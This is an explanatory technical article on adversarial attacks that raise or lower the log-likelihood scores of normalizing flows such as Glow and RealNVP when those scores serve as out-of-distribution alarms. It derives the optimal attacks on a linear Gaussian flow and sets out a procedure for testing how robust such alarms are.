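# Adversarial attacks on the likelihood scores of normalizing flows

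## How a flow model scores an input and how the score becomes an alarm

A normalizing flow is a generative neural network that learns from examples, usually images, and can then produce similar ones. It maps an image to a point of simple random noise through a chain of invertible steps, and the same steps in reverse turn noise into an image. Because the steps are invertible, the flow can also compute an exact score for every input. This score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to the input. A high score is taken as a sign that the input resembles the training data.

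A score of this kind could serve as an alarm. A classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will label a chest X-ray as one of the ten, but a low score could warn that the X-ray is out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) gives medical imaging as a case where such warnings matter, since a wrong one could lead to a false diagnosis. However, small, deliberate changes to the pixels can greatly raise or lower the score, and where it is vulnerable depends on how the model computes it.

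### The change-of-variables formula

Write $f$ for the map from an input $x$ with $D$ values to a noise point $z = f(x)$, and $p_Z$ for the density of the noise, nearly always a standard Gaussian. The score is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first part, the latent term, is high when the input lands near the centre of the Gaussian and falls with the square of the distance from it. The second part, the volume term, depends on the Jacobian $\partial f/\partial x$, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ stretches a tiny volume around $x$. Stretching raises the density because a small patch of data space then has all the probability of the larger patch of noise space it maps to.

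Suppose one-dimensional data follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.1. The flow $z = (x-\mu)/0.1$ maps them to a standard Gaussian. It stretches distances tenfold, so the volume term is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ everywhere. At the mean, $z = 0$, the latent term is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \approx -0.92$, and the score is about 1.38 nats (the unit of log-likelihood under natural logarithms). At three standard deviations from the mean, $z = 3$, the latent term is lower by $3^2/2 = 4.5$, and the score is about $-3.12$. The score at the mean can be positive because a density can exceed one, and only the integral of the density over a region is a probability.

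If the map instead stretches a hundredfold, the volume term rises to 4.61, so an input at the mean gains 2.30 nats. But the input three standard deviations from the mean now maps to $z = 30$ and scores about $-446$. Strong stretching raises the score of inputs that map near the centre and makes the score very steep everywhere else. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that, because of the volume term, training favours greater sensitivity to small changes in the input, which many older training penalties were designed to reduce.

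(Papers differ on which direction they call $f$. Pope and colleagues write it for the map from noise to data, which puts a minus sign before the volume term. The score is the same.)

### Coupling layers

For an arbitrary network, calculating the determinant would take an impractical amount of computation. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. The Jacobian for one such image has 9.4 million entries, and computing its determinant with a general-purpose method takes on the order of $3{,}072^3$ operations, about 29 billion.

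Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, avoid this with the affine coupling layer. The layer splits its input into two parts, copies the first part unchanged, and uses it to scale and shift the second:

$$y_a = x_a, \qquad y_b = x_b \odot \exp(s(x_a)) + t(x_a).$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are neural networks and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Since $y_a$ doesn't depend on $x_b$, the Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. These are 1 for the copied values and $\exp(s_j)$ for the scaled ones. The log-determinant is therefore $\sum_j s_j(x_a)$, and the layer has already computed each term. A layer that only shifts values adds nothing to the volume term.

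To invert the layer, the model subtracts $t(y_a)$ and then multiplies by $\exp(-s(y_a))$, which takes as little computation as applying the layer. Neither direction requires an inverse of $s$ or $t$, so these networks can be arbitrarily deep. Each layer leaves part of the image unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two parts. The volume term is the sum of the log-determinants of all the layers.

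RealNVP, which Dinh and colleagues built this way, stacks affine coupling layers that split the image alternately by a checkerboard of pixels and by channel. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) adds two learned invertible operations before each coupling layer, one that rescales every channel and one that mixes the channels. Most of the published attacks on flow scores concern these two models. An attacker needs little more than the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, which ordinary backpropagation provides because both models are differentiable from end to end.

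### Whole-number pixels and bits per dimension

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while a flow spreads density over continuous values. This mismatch can ruin training, because the flow can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density in ever narrower spikes at the whole numbers while learning nothing about the images. The usual remedy is dequantization, which adds fresh noise $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to every value before each pass.

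Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, set out why the noise helps. Let $Q(x) = \int p(x+u)\,du$ be the total probability that the model places in the unit cube next to the stored image $x$. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\log p(x+u)] \le \log Q(x).$$

$Q(x)$ is a genuine probability, so its logarithm cannot exceed zero, and the spikes no longer pay.

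A flow's score is exact for the noisy point $x+u$, but for the stored image it is, on average, a lower bound on its log-likelihood. The score also varies randomly between passes because, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) note in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, each pass draws new noise and maps the image to a different latent point. Comparisons of an image before and after an attack should therefore use the same noise for both, or average over many draws.

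Raw log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so most work on images reports bits per dimension. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) writes it as the average over the data of

$$\frac{-\log p(x)}{D \log 2}.$$

A lower score in bits per dimension means that the model assigns the input a higher likelihood. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the score as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, give or take a small overhead. An uncompressed file uses 8 bits per colour value. On CIFAR-10, Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.49 bits per dimension for RealNVP and 3.35 for Glow.

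Dividing by $D$ makes large differences look small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a difference of one bit per dimension is 3,072 bits in total, or a factor of $2^{3072}$ in density. The gap of 0.14 bits per dimension between RealNVP and Glow is about 430 bits per image.

The figure also depends on the evaluation procedure. *Flow++* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a later coupling-layer model, scored 3.12 on CIFAR-10 with one noise sample per image and 3.08 with 16,384. In a separate comparison of partly trained models, replacing the learned noise with uniform noise raised the figure by about 0.127. The formula must also correct for pixel scaling. If the code first rescales the values to the range 0 to 1, the log density rises by 8 bits per value, and the formula has to add those 8 bits back. Without this correction, Glow's 3.35 becomes −4.65.

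### The threshold alarm and its errors

The simplest way to act on a score is a threshold alarm. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the recipe: compute the scores of normal validation data, choose a threshold that gives a tolerable rate of false alarms, and from then on flag every input that scores below it. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold of −1.93 flags everything more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. That is 1% of normal data, and the input at three standard deviations, with its −3.12, sets the alarm off. (In bits per dimension the direction flips, and the alarm flags whatever lies above the threshold.)

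Such an alarm can go off for a normal input that scores below the threshold, or miss an abnormal input that scores above it. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so detectors with different thresholds are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the AUROC can be read as a probability. For a flow, it is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. An AUROC below 50% means that abnormal inputs score higher than normal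 ones more often than not.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but an operator uses only one, so a detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the measure is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. If 100 of a million inputs are abnormal and the threshold flags 1% of normal data, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 abnormal inputs, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A test of a safety alarm should at least report the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

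Each of the two attacks on flow scores causes one of the two errors. A lowering attack makes a small change to a normal input to reduce its score as far as possible, which causes false alarms. The attacker might want a legitimate scan rejected, or so many warnings that the staff switch the alarm off. A raising attack changes an out-of-distribution input to increase its score and get it past the alarm, which causes misses. Resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to the other, since a model whose scores hardly ever drop might give high scores to nearly every input.

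### What the attacker knows and may change

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attacker. For classifiers, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) specifies in advance the set of changes the attacker may make, and the same framework applies to scores. The specification also has to cover what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A weaker attacker knows only roughly how the model works and what data it was trained on, so they have to build the attack on a substitute model, and it may not transfer to the real one.

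An alarm's success can depend on whether the attacker has access to the density model. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) tested a threshold alarm based on PixelCNN, a likelihood model that predicts an image pixel by pixel and isn't a flow. With the threshold at 4.68 bits per dimension, the alarm flagged 1% of normal images and 99.7% of images altered to fool a classifier. When the attacker had access to the density model and searched for images that fooled the classifier and also scored well, the alarm caught none of them at the same false-alarm rate.

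The other part is the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which limits the size of the change $\delta$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no single value may move by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the overall length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ may not exceed $\epsilon$. The same budget therefore allows very different changes under the two norms. On the 0 to 255 scale, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets every value in a CIFAR-10 image move by 8, about 3% of the range, for a total $\ell_2$ length of about 443. An $\ell_2$ budget of 8 lets one value move by 8, or all 3,072 values move by about 0.14 each. Pope and colleagues use $\ell_2$ for their theory of linear flows and $\ell_\infty$ for their experiments on images, so the two sets of budgets are not directly comparable.

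With $\ell_\infty$ the quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They devised it for classifiers. To lower a flow's score instead, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input and move every value by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \log p(x)).$$

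With a plus sign, the attack raises the score. The method is strong because the input has many dimensions. Suppose the score of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.1 nats when any one pixel value changes by one level. With $\epsilon = 1$, or one grey level, the 3,072 small changes all move the score in the same direction, for a total of about 307 nats if the score is roughly linear over so short a distance. If each change had a random sign instead, most would cancel, and the score would typically shift by only about 5.5 nats, up or down. The attack's shift is larger by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of pixel values.

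Random noise within the same budget is the right baseline for an attack, because noise alone can lower a flow's score by making a clean photograph speckled. Without that baseline, the score after an attack doesn't show how much of the drop came from the attack's search and how much any disturbance of that size would have caused. Pope and colleagues draw their noise uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, which gives it about 58% of the $\ell_2$ length of an attack that moves every value by the full $\epsilon$. Randomly adding or subtracting the full $\epsilon$ at every value would make a stricter comparison.

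Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the current point.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the score (or raises it).
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
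5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, and perhaps run the whole search again from other starting points.

The result is only the worst input that the search found. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were classifiers, however, and the losses may not cluster this way when the target is a flow's score. Stopping the search early can also miss worse inputs. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately, so a score that holds up against ten steps of PGD may still fail against a longer run.

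### From novelty detection to attacks on flows

The idea of using density to detect unfamiliar inputs is older than flows. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of error for neural networks in industrial use and proposed a way to measure an input's novelty. Image models with tractable likelihoods revived the idea. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) reported that images altered to fool classifiers lie mainly in low-density regions, whichever attack produced them, and that a density model could detect the alterations. The PixelCNN alarm that later detected nothing came from this line of work.

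In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that flows and other likelihood models often score an unfamiliar dataset above their own training data, even without an attacker. In November 2019, Pope and colleagues published the first study of attacks on the scores of flows, using small input changes to raise and lower the scores of Glow and RealNVP. They wrote that they knew of no earlier work on the adversarial robustness of likelihood-based models. That was correct for flows, but a result on PixelCNN, another likelihood-based model, had come out the year before.

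*Image Generation Models* (2026) dates the decline of flows to around 2021 and 2022, when diffusion models and transformers took over image generation, and credits their revival to a team at Apple and its model TarFlow. TarFlow, introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024), cuts an image into patches and uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to compute a scale and a shift for each patch from the patches before it. The Jacobian is again triangular, and *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) gives the likelihood of these models by the same change-of-variables formula as for RealNVP, so an attacker could follow the gradient of the score here too. However, *STARFlow* (2025) applies the design to a compressed code of the image, so its score is the likelihood of the code rather than of the pixels.

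Most of this newer work is about generating images. *Flowing Backwards* (2025) improves TarFlow's samples on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, at 256 × 256 pixels. Scientists also use flows, some to draw samples from complicated distributions and some for the density itself. *Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows* (2025), which builds on TarFlow, is an example of the first use. *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025) is an example of the second. It fits a small RealNVP to features of maps that trace cosmic matter through its distortion of galaxy images, to detect flaws in the modelling behind the maps. This task is close to the novelty detection of 1994.

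## Working out the strongest attack on a linear flow

PGD returns the worst input it has found, and on a deep flow nobody can easily check whether a worse one exists. On a linear flow, a few lines of algebra give the strongest attack exactly. The flow is a single step, $f(x) = A^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $A$ is a fixed invertible matrix. Its inverse turns standard Gaussian noise into Gaussian data with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma = AA^\top$. Pope and colleagues use this model for their theory. It is far too simple for photographs, but it shows which properties of a density make the score easy to move. Testers can also check attack code against its exact solution.

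The score of a linear flow is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(2\pi\Sigma).$$

A linear map scales volume by the same factor everywhere, so the volume term is the same for every input. An attack can therefore change only the latent term, whereas in a deep flow it can change both. The square root of $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction.

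### The lowering attack

Gaussian data form an ellipsoidal cloud. The axes of the cloud are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ are the variances of the data along them. Let $U$ be the matrix with these eigenvectors as columns. Write $v = U^\top(x-\mu)$ for the input's position relative to the mean, and $a = U^\top\delta$ for the attacker's change, both measured along the axes. Changing to these coordinates leaves all lengths as they were, so the $\ell_2$ budget is still $\|a\| \le \epsilon$. The drop in the score is then

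$$L(a) = \sum_i \frac{v_i a_i + \tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The $v_i a_i$ term can be positive or negative, depending on where the input lies, but the $a_i^2$ term is a loss for every input.

$L$ curves upwards in every direction, so its maximum lies on the edge of the budget, where $\|a\| = \epsilon$. To find it, subtract $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(\|a\|^2 - \epsilon^2)$ from $L$, where $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each $a_i$ to zero:

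$$\frac{v_i + a_i}{\lambda_i} = \eta a_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i = \frac{v_i}{\eta\lambda_i - 1}.$$

The multiplier has to make the length come out right:

$$\sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{(\eta\lambda_i - 1)^2} = \epsilon^2.$$

This equation usually has several solutions, because the derivative also vanishes at points that are not the maximum. The largest solution gives the maximum, and it is never below $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance. If the input deviates at all along the axis with this variance, the left side of the equation falls steadily from infinity to zero above $1/\lambda_{\min}$, so exactly one solution lies there and bisection can find it. *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems* (Rontsis, Goulart and Nakatsukasa, 2019) sets out the general theory of optimizing a quadratic function on a sphere.

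With this $\eta$, every denominator is positive, so the attack moves the input further from the mean along every axis on which it already deviates. The movement relative to the existing deviation is largest along the axis with the smallest variance.

(Pope and colleagues write the same result as $a_i = c_i/(1 - 2\eta\lambda_i)$, with a multiplier half as large. Anyone who takes the formula from their paper should use $c = U^\top(\mu - x)$, as in their proof, because the theorem itself misprints $c$.)

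*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) derived the same perturbation six months earlier, for a classifier that compares two Gaussians. It traces the vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. The budget limits the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length, but the score depends on Mahalanobis distance, which can be large even when the $\ell_2$ length is small. The paper also proves that, among Gaussians with the same total variance, the spherical one is the least vulnerable on average to an attacker who is penalized for larger perturbations instead of being held to a fixed budget.

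For a spherical Gaussian, where every $\lambda_i$ equals the same $\lambda$, the solution is $a = \epsilon v/\|v\|$. The attack moves the input straight away from the mean, at a cost of

$$\frac{\epsilon\|v\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2}{\lambda}.$$

At the mean, $v$ is zero and the equation for $\eta$ has no solution. But the loss there is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$, which is largest when the whole step goes along the axis of least variance, in either direction. The maximum loss is $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$.

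The same difficulty, which Rontsis and colleagues call the hard case, can arise for inputs away from the mean when they have no deviation along the thinnest axis. If the equation then has no solution above $1/\lambda_{\min}$, the multiplier equals $1/\lambda_{\min}$. The formula still gives the movement along the other axes, and the attack uses the rest of the budget to move along the thinnest axis in either direction.

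All of this relies on the $\ell_2$ budget. Under $\ell_\infty$ the allowed changes fill a cube, and the maximum lies at one of its corners. A cube in 3,072 dimensions has $2^{3072}$ corners, and for a general covariance there is no comparable formula for identifying the right one.

### The raising attack

The theory of Pope and colleagues covers only lowering, but the raising attack on a linear flow is the easier of the two to derive. The attacker now wants to minimize $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (v_i + a_i)^2/\lambda_i$, which has a single minimum, at the mean. If the budget is at least $\|v\|$, the attacker moves the input to the mean and can do no better. Otherwise the best change again uses the whole budget. With a multiplier $\kappa > 0$, the same steps as before give

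$$a_i = -\frac{v_i}{1 + \kappa\lambda_i}, \qquad \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{(1 + \kappa\lambda_i)^2} = \epsilon^2.$$

This is the lowering formula with $\eta = -\kappa$. The left side of the second equation falls from $\|v\|^2$ at $\kappa = 0$ towards zero, so there is always exactly one solution and no hard case. The attack moves the input towards the mean along every axis and removes the largest share of the deviation along the axes with the smallest variance.

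A raising attack can increase the score by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i v_i^2/\lambda_i$, the difference between the score at the Gaussian's mean, where the density is highest, and the input's score. The loss from a lowering attack has no such limit and grows with the square of the budget once the budget is large. The best lowering attack also changes the score more than the best raising attack at any fixed budget. Reversing the best raising step $a$ flips the sign of the part of $L$ with $v_i a_i$, while the part with $a_i^2$ lowers the score in either direction. The reversed step therefore lowers the score by $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$ more than the original step raised it.

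*Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026) includes a raising attack of this kind in its security test of a scheme that authenticates quantum devices by Mahalanobis distance. The adversary takes a genuine sample from one device and runs PGD under an $\ell_2$ budget to bring it as close as possible, in Mahalanobis distance, to another device's profile. The budget is scaled by each feature's standard deviation. If the Gaussian's thin axis lies along a single feature, this scaling shrinks the permitted change along it and removes the attacker's advantage there. A thin direction that comes from correlations among several features remains after the scaling.

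### A thin Gaussian in two dimensions

For a Gaussian with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, a step of 0.3 from the mean along the first axis lowers the log-likelihood by $0.3^2/2 = 0.045$ nats. The same step along the second axis lowers it by $0.3^2/0.02 = 4.5$ nats, a hundred times as much.

Suppose the input is at $(0, 0.2)$, two standard deviations from the mean along the thin axis, and the budget is 0.2. The best raising attack moves the input to the mean and increases the log-likelihood by $0.2^2/0.02 = 2$ nats. The best lowering attack moves it to $(0, 0.4)$ and decreases the log-likelihood by $(0.4^2 - 0.2^2)/0.02 = 6$ nats. The difference of 4 nats is the $\sum_i a_i^2/\lambda_i$ from the reversal argument.

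At $(1, 0.1)$, one standard deviation out along both axes, finding each attack requires solving for its multiplier. With a budget of 0.3, the equation for the lowering attack gives $\eta \approx 133.3$. The attack moves the input by 0.0076 along the wide axis and 0.2999 along the thin one, which lowers the log-likelihood by 7.5 nats. For the raising attack, $\kappa \approx 2.5$, and the input moves to about $(0.716, 0.002)$. This removes 98% of the deviation along the thin axis but only 28% along the wide one, and raises the log-likelihood by 0.74 nats out of a possible 1.

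| Start | Budget | Largest loss (nats) | Largest gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$, the mean | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| $(0, 0.2)$ | 0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| $(1, 0.1)$ | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.26 |

A gradient attack can perform very differently on the last two rows, even though they look alike. At $(1, 0.1)$, a single step of length 0.3 along the gradient lowers the log-likelihood by 7.47 nats, almost the full 7.5. At $(1, 0)$, the gradient points along the wide axis because the input has no deviation along the thin one. Following it moves the input to $(1.3, 0)$ and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.35 nats, less than a tenth of what the best attack achieves. This is the hard case again, and it is why PGD should start at a random point inside the budget. Even a tiny deviation along the thin axis gives the gradient a component in that direction, which later steps amplify.

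A search from a random start can also miss the strongest attack. At $(0, 0.2)$ with a larger budget of 0.5, the best attack moves the input to $(0, 0.7)$ and lowers the log-likelihood by 22.5 nats. The point $(0, -0.3)$, on the far side of the mean, is also a local maximum of the loss, but it lowers the log-likelihood by only 2.5 nats. About a quarter of the points inside the budget lie on that side, and a search that starts from one of them will generally end at this weaker maximum. Rontsis and colleagues cite a proof that a quadratic on a sphere has at most one local optimum that is not global, so a handful of starts is normally enough on a linear flow. Deep flows have no such guarantee. An attack program that misses either of these known answers on a two-dimensional Gaussian is unlikely to give a trustworthy result on Glow.

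### Why high dimension favours the attacker

The thin axis made the attack strong in two dimensions, but in high dimension an attack can be strong without one. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, has variance 1 in every direction. By the formula for the spherical case, a lowering attack of length 5 reduces the log-likelihood by $5\|x\| + 12.5$ nats, so the drop for a typical input depends on how far that input lies from the mean.

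A typical input $x$ lies far from the mean. Its squared length is the sum of 3,072 squared values that each average 1, so its length is close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. The length varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. *Persistent Classification* (2024) gives a form of the Gaussian annulus theorem with a looser bound, by which at least 99.6% of inputs have a length within 10 of $\sqrt{3072}$. Nearly all the data therefore lie in a thin shell around the mean, and almost none lie near the mean, where the density is highest.

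The attack therefore lowers the log-likelihood by about $5 \times 55.4 + 12.5 \approx 290$ nats on average. A random step of the same length lowers it by $12.5$ nats plus 5 times the component of $x$ along the step's direction. That component has mean zero and standard deviation 1, so the average drop is 12.5 nats, with a standard deviation of about 5. For the attack, the component is the input's full length, about 55.4. A direction chosen without looking at the input is almost perpendicular to it. Vaswani notes in *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML* that the normalized inner product of two independent random vectors is of order $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is about 0.018 here.

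In two dimensions, the gap between the attack and a random step would be small. An input lies 1.25 from the mean on average, so an attack of length 5 would lower the log-likelihood by about 18.8 nats, compared with an average of 12.5 for a random step of the same length. Adding dimensions doesn't change the average drop from a random step of fixed length, but the drop from the attack grows with $\sqrt{D}$.

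The attacked input might look almost the same to a person. Every value moves about 9% further from its mean, which on an image would resemble a slight increase in contrast. The loss of 290 nats is only about 0.14 bits per dimension, but it is large compared with the standard deviation of scores for ordinary inputs from this Gaussian, which is about 39 nats. A threshold alarm that flags 1% of ordinary inputs would flag practically all of them after the attack, and about 2.3% after a random step. For a typical input, an attack of length 1.65 is enough to set off the alarm.

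Linear classifiers show a similar gap. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves that random noise spread evenly over all directions must be longer than the worst-case change by a factor of order $\sqrt{D}$ to alter the label. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows that if a linear model makes even a few errors under noise, there must be errors much closer to the clean image. The factor is smaller for the Gaussian score. A random step needs a length of about 13.6 to bring a typical input to the alarm's threshold, which is about eight times the 1.65 that the attack needs, rather than the 55 times that $\sqrt{D}$ would suggest. This is because the score is curved, so a random step lowers it on average even though the step's direction is unrelated to the input. On a linear classifier, a random step is as likely to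 move the input away from the decision boundary as toward it.

Because of this curvature, the attack's advantage over noise depends on the budget, so a ratio between the two means little unless the budget is given. In this Gaussian, the ratio of the attack's average drop in log-likelihood to that of noise is $1 + 2\|x\|/\epsilon$, which is about 112 for a step of length 1, 23 for a step of length 5 and 3 for a step as long as the input itself.

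The raising attack is nearly as strong here as the lowering attack. With a budget of 5, it gains about $277 - 12.5 \approx 265$ nats. The score is still capped at its value at the mode, but that is about 1,536 nats above the score of a typical input, far more than a small budget can gain. The difference between the two attacks matters mainly when the budget is comparable to the input's distance from the mean, as it was in two dimensions. Because the cap is so high, a raising attack can also move an input into a region where scores are far above those of normal data and the model almost never generates a sample.

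### One change for every input

So far the attacker has tailored each change to the input. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every input, which requires no access to the input beforehand. For a linear flow whose data really do follow its Gaussian, Pope and colleagues derive the one that lowers the average score the most. The deviations $v_i$ average zero over the data, so the part of $L$ that depends on the input disappears:

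$$\mathbb{E}[L(a)] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

This is the same expression as the loss at the mean, so the same perturbation maximizes it. The best universal perturbation spends the whole budget along the axis of least variance, in either direction, and lowers the log-likelihood by $\epsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$ on average.

The advantage of tailoring the perturbation to each input depends on the shape of the Gaussian. In the two-dimensional example with a budget of 0.3, the universal perturbation lowers the score by 4.5 nats on average, against about 6.9 for the best tailored attacks. It raises the score of the roughly 7% of inputs that lie far enough out on the opposite side of the mean. In the spherical Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, a universal perturbation of length 5 lowers the score by 12.5 nats on average, exactly as much as a random step, because no axis is thinner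 than any other. A tailored attack of the same length lowers it by a further 277 nats, entirely because the attacker knows the input. A fixed change that lowers nearly every score by much more than random noise of the same length is therefore a sign that the density has thin directions. A model trained on natural images has many such directions to learn, since neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal.

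An obvious defence is to add the universal perturbation $\delta$ to all the training data and fit the flow again. This shifts the mean of the data to $\mu + \delta$ but leaves the covariance $\Sigma$ unchanged. A linear flow trained to maximize likelihood learns exactly these two quantities, so the centre of the Gaussian moves but its thin axis stays as thin as before.

Pope and colleagues remark that the retrained model is as sensitive as the original. That is right for data centred on the new mean, but clean data now score lower. In the two-dimensional example, with $\delta = (0, 0.3)$, clean inputs lie 0.3 off centre along the thin axis and lose 4.5 nats on average before any attack. An attacker who then subtracts $\delta$ instead of adding it puts them 0.6 off centre, and the average loss rises to $0.6^2/0.02 = 18$ nats, four times the loss from the attack before the defence. To make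 the flow less sensitive, training has to widen the thin axis. Retraining on attacks tailored to each input does this, but it lowers the likelihood of clean data.

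## Testing how far the scores of normal images can be lowered

No formula gives the strongest attack for lowering a deep flow's scores, so a tester has to search for it. The test measures how many normal images the tester can push below the alarm's threshold without changing any pixel value by more than a set amount.

1. Score clean validation images and fix the threshold.
2. Run PGD on separate normal images, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss.
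3. Round the results to whole pixel values between 0 and 255 and score them again with new dequantization noise.
4. Add random noise of the same size to the same images and score those.
5. Count how many clean, noisy and attacked images fall below the threshold.

### Threshold and loss

The tester sets the threshold before the attack so that nobody can adjust it afterwards to improve the result. *FlowGuard* (2026), a detector for attempts to copy an energy network's intrusion detection model, takes its threshold from the lower tail of the scores of legitimate validation data. The validation data must be separate from the training data, because a flow tends to score its training images slightly higher, which would put the threshold too high and flag too many new images. The validation set must also be large. With 1,000 images, a 1% threshold depends on the ten lowest scores, and the true false-alarm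 rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

The attack uses $-\log p(x)$ as its loss, so it needs no label. The gradient has to include both the latent term and the volume term. The attack is the same whether the loss is measured in nats or bits per dimension, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

Images that fool a classifier needn't have low likelihoods, so reusing them may not show how far a flow's scores can be lowered. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, criticize earlier evaluations for attacking the classifier instead of the detector. When they attacked the detection score directly on CIFAR-10, almost all the defences they re-examined did worse than random guessing. Those detectors weren't flows, but a tester could make the same mistake with a flow.

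### Budget, step size and number of steps

The smallest possible budget for a stored image is one grey level. A budget of 8 is common on CIFAR-10, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue for it because, they say, changes of this size don't alter how an image looks. A flow's score can collapse at much smaller budgets, so testing at 1, 2, 4 and 8 shows where the alarm begins to fail, which a single test at 8 would not.

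The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. A common setting is ten steps of size 2 at a budget of 8, which *FlowPure* (2025) uses to test a defence that cleans attacked images. These steps can move a value by 20 levels in total, more than the 16-level width of its permitted range. Fifty steps of 0.1 could move it by only 5, so the attack would never use its full budget.

Ten steps may still be too few for the search to converge. In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 steps against detectors of defects in industrial and medical images, with a budget of 8/255, the same 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the detectors in their comparison was a flow. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so 1,000 steps on 1,000 images take a million of each. Running the long attack on only a few hundred images takes less compute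 and can show whether it lowers their scores much further than the short one. Starting the search from several random points for each image and keeping the lowest score guards against searches that get stuck.

### Dequantization, clipping and the noise baseline

Dequantization noise can be as large as one grey level, which is comparable to an attack budget of 1. If the attack uses the same noise sample at every step, it may find a change that works only with that sample. Drawing new noise at every step and averaging the gradient over a few draws makes the attack target the stored image instead. The final scoring should use draws that were not used in the attack, and the same draws for the clean and attacked versions. The threshold has to be based on the same number of draws per image, because averaging over more draws narrows the spread of the scores.

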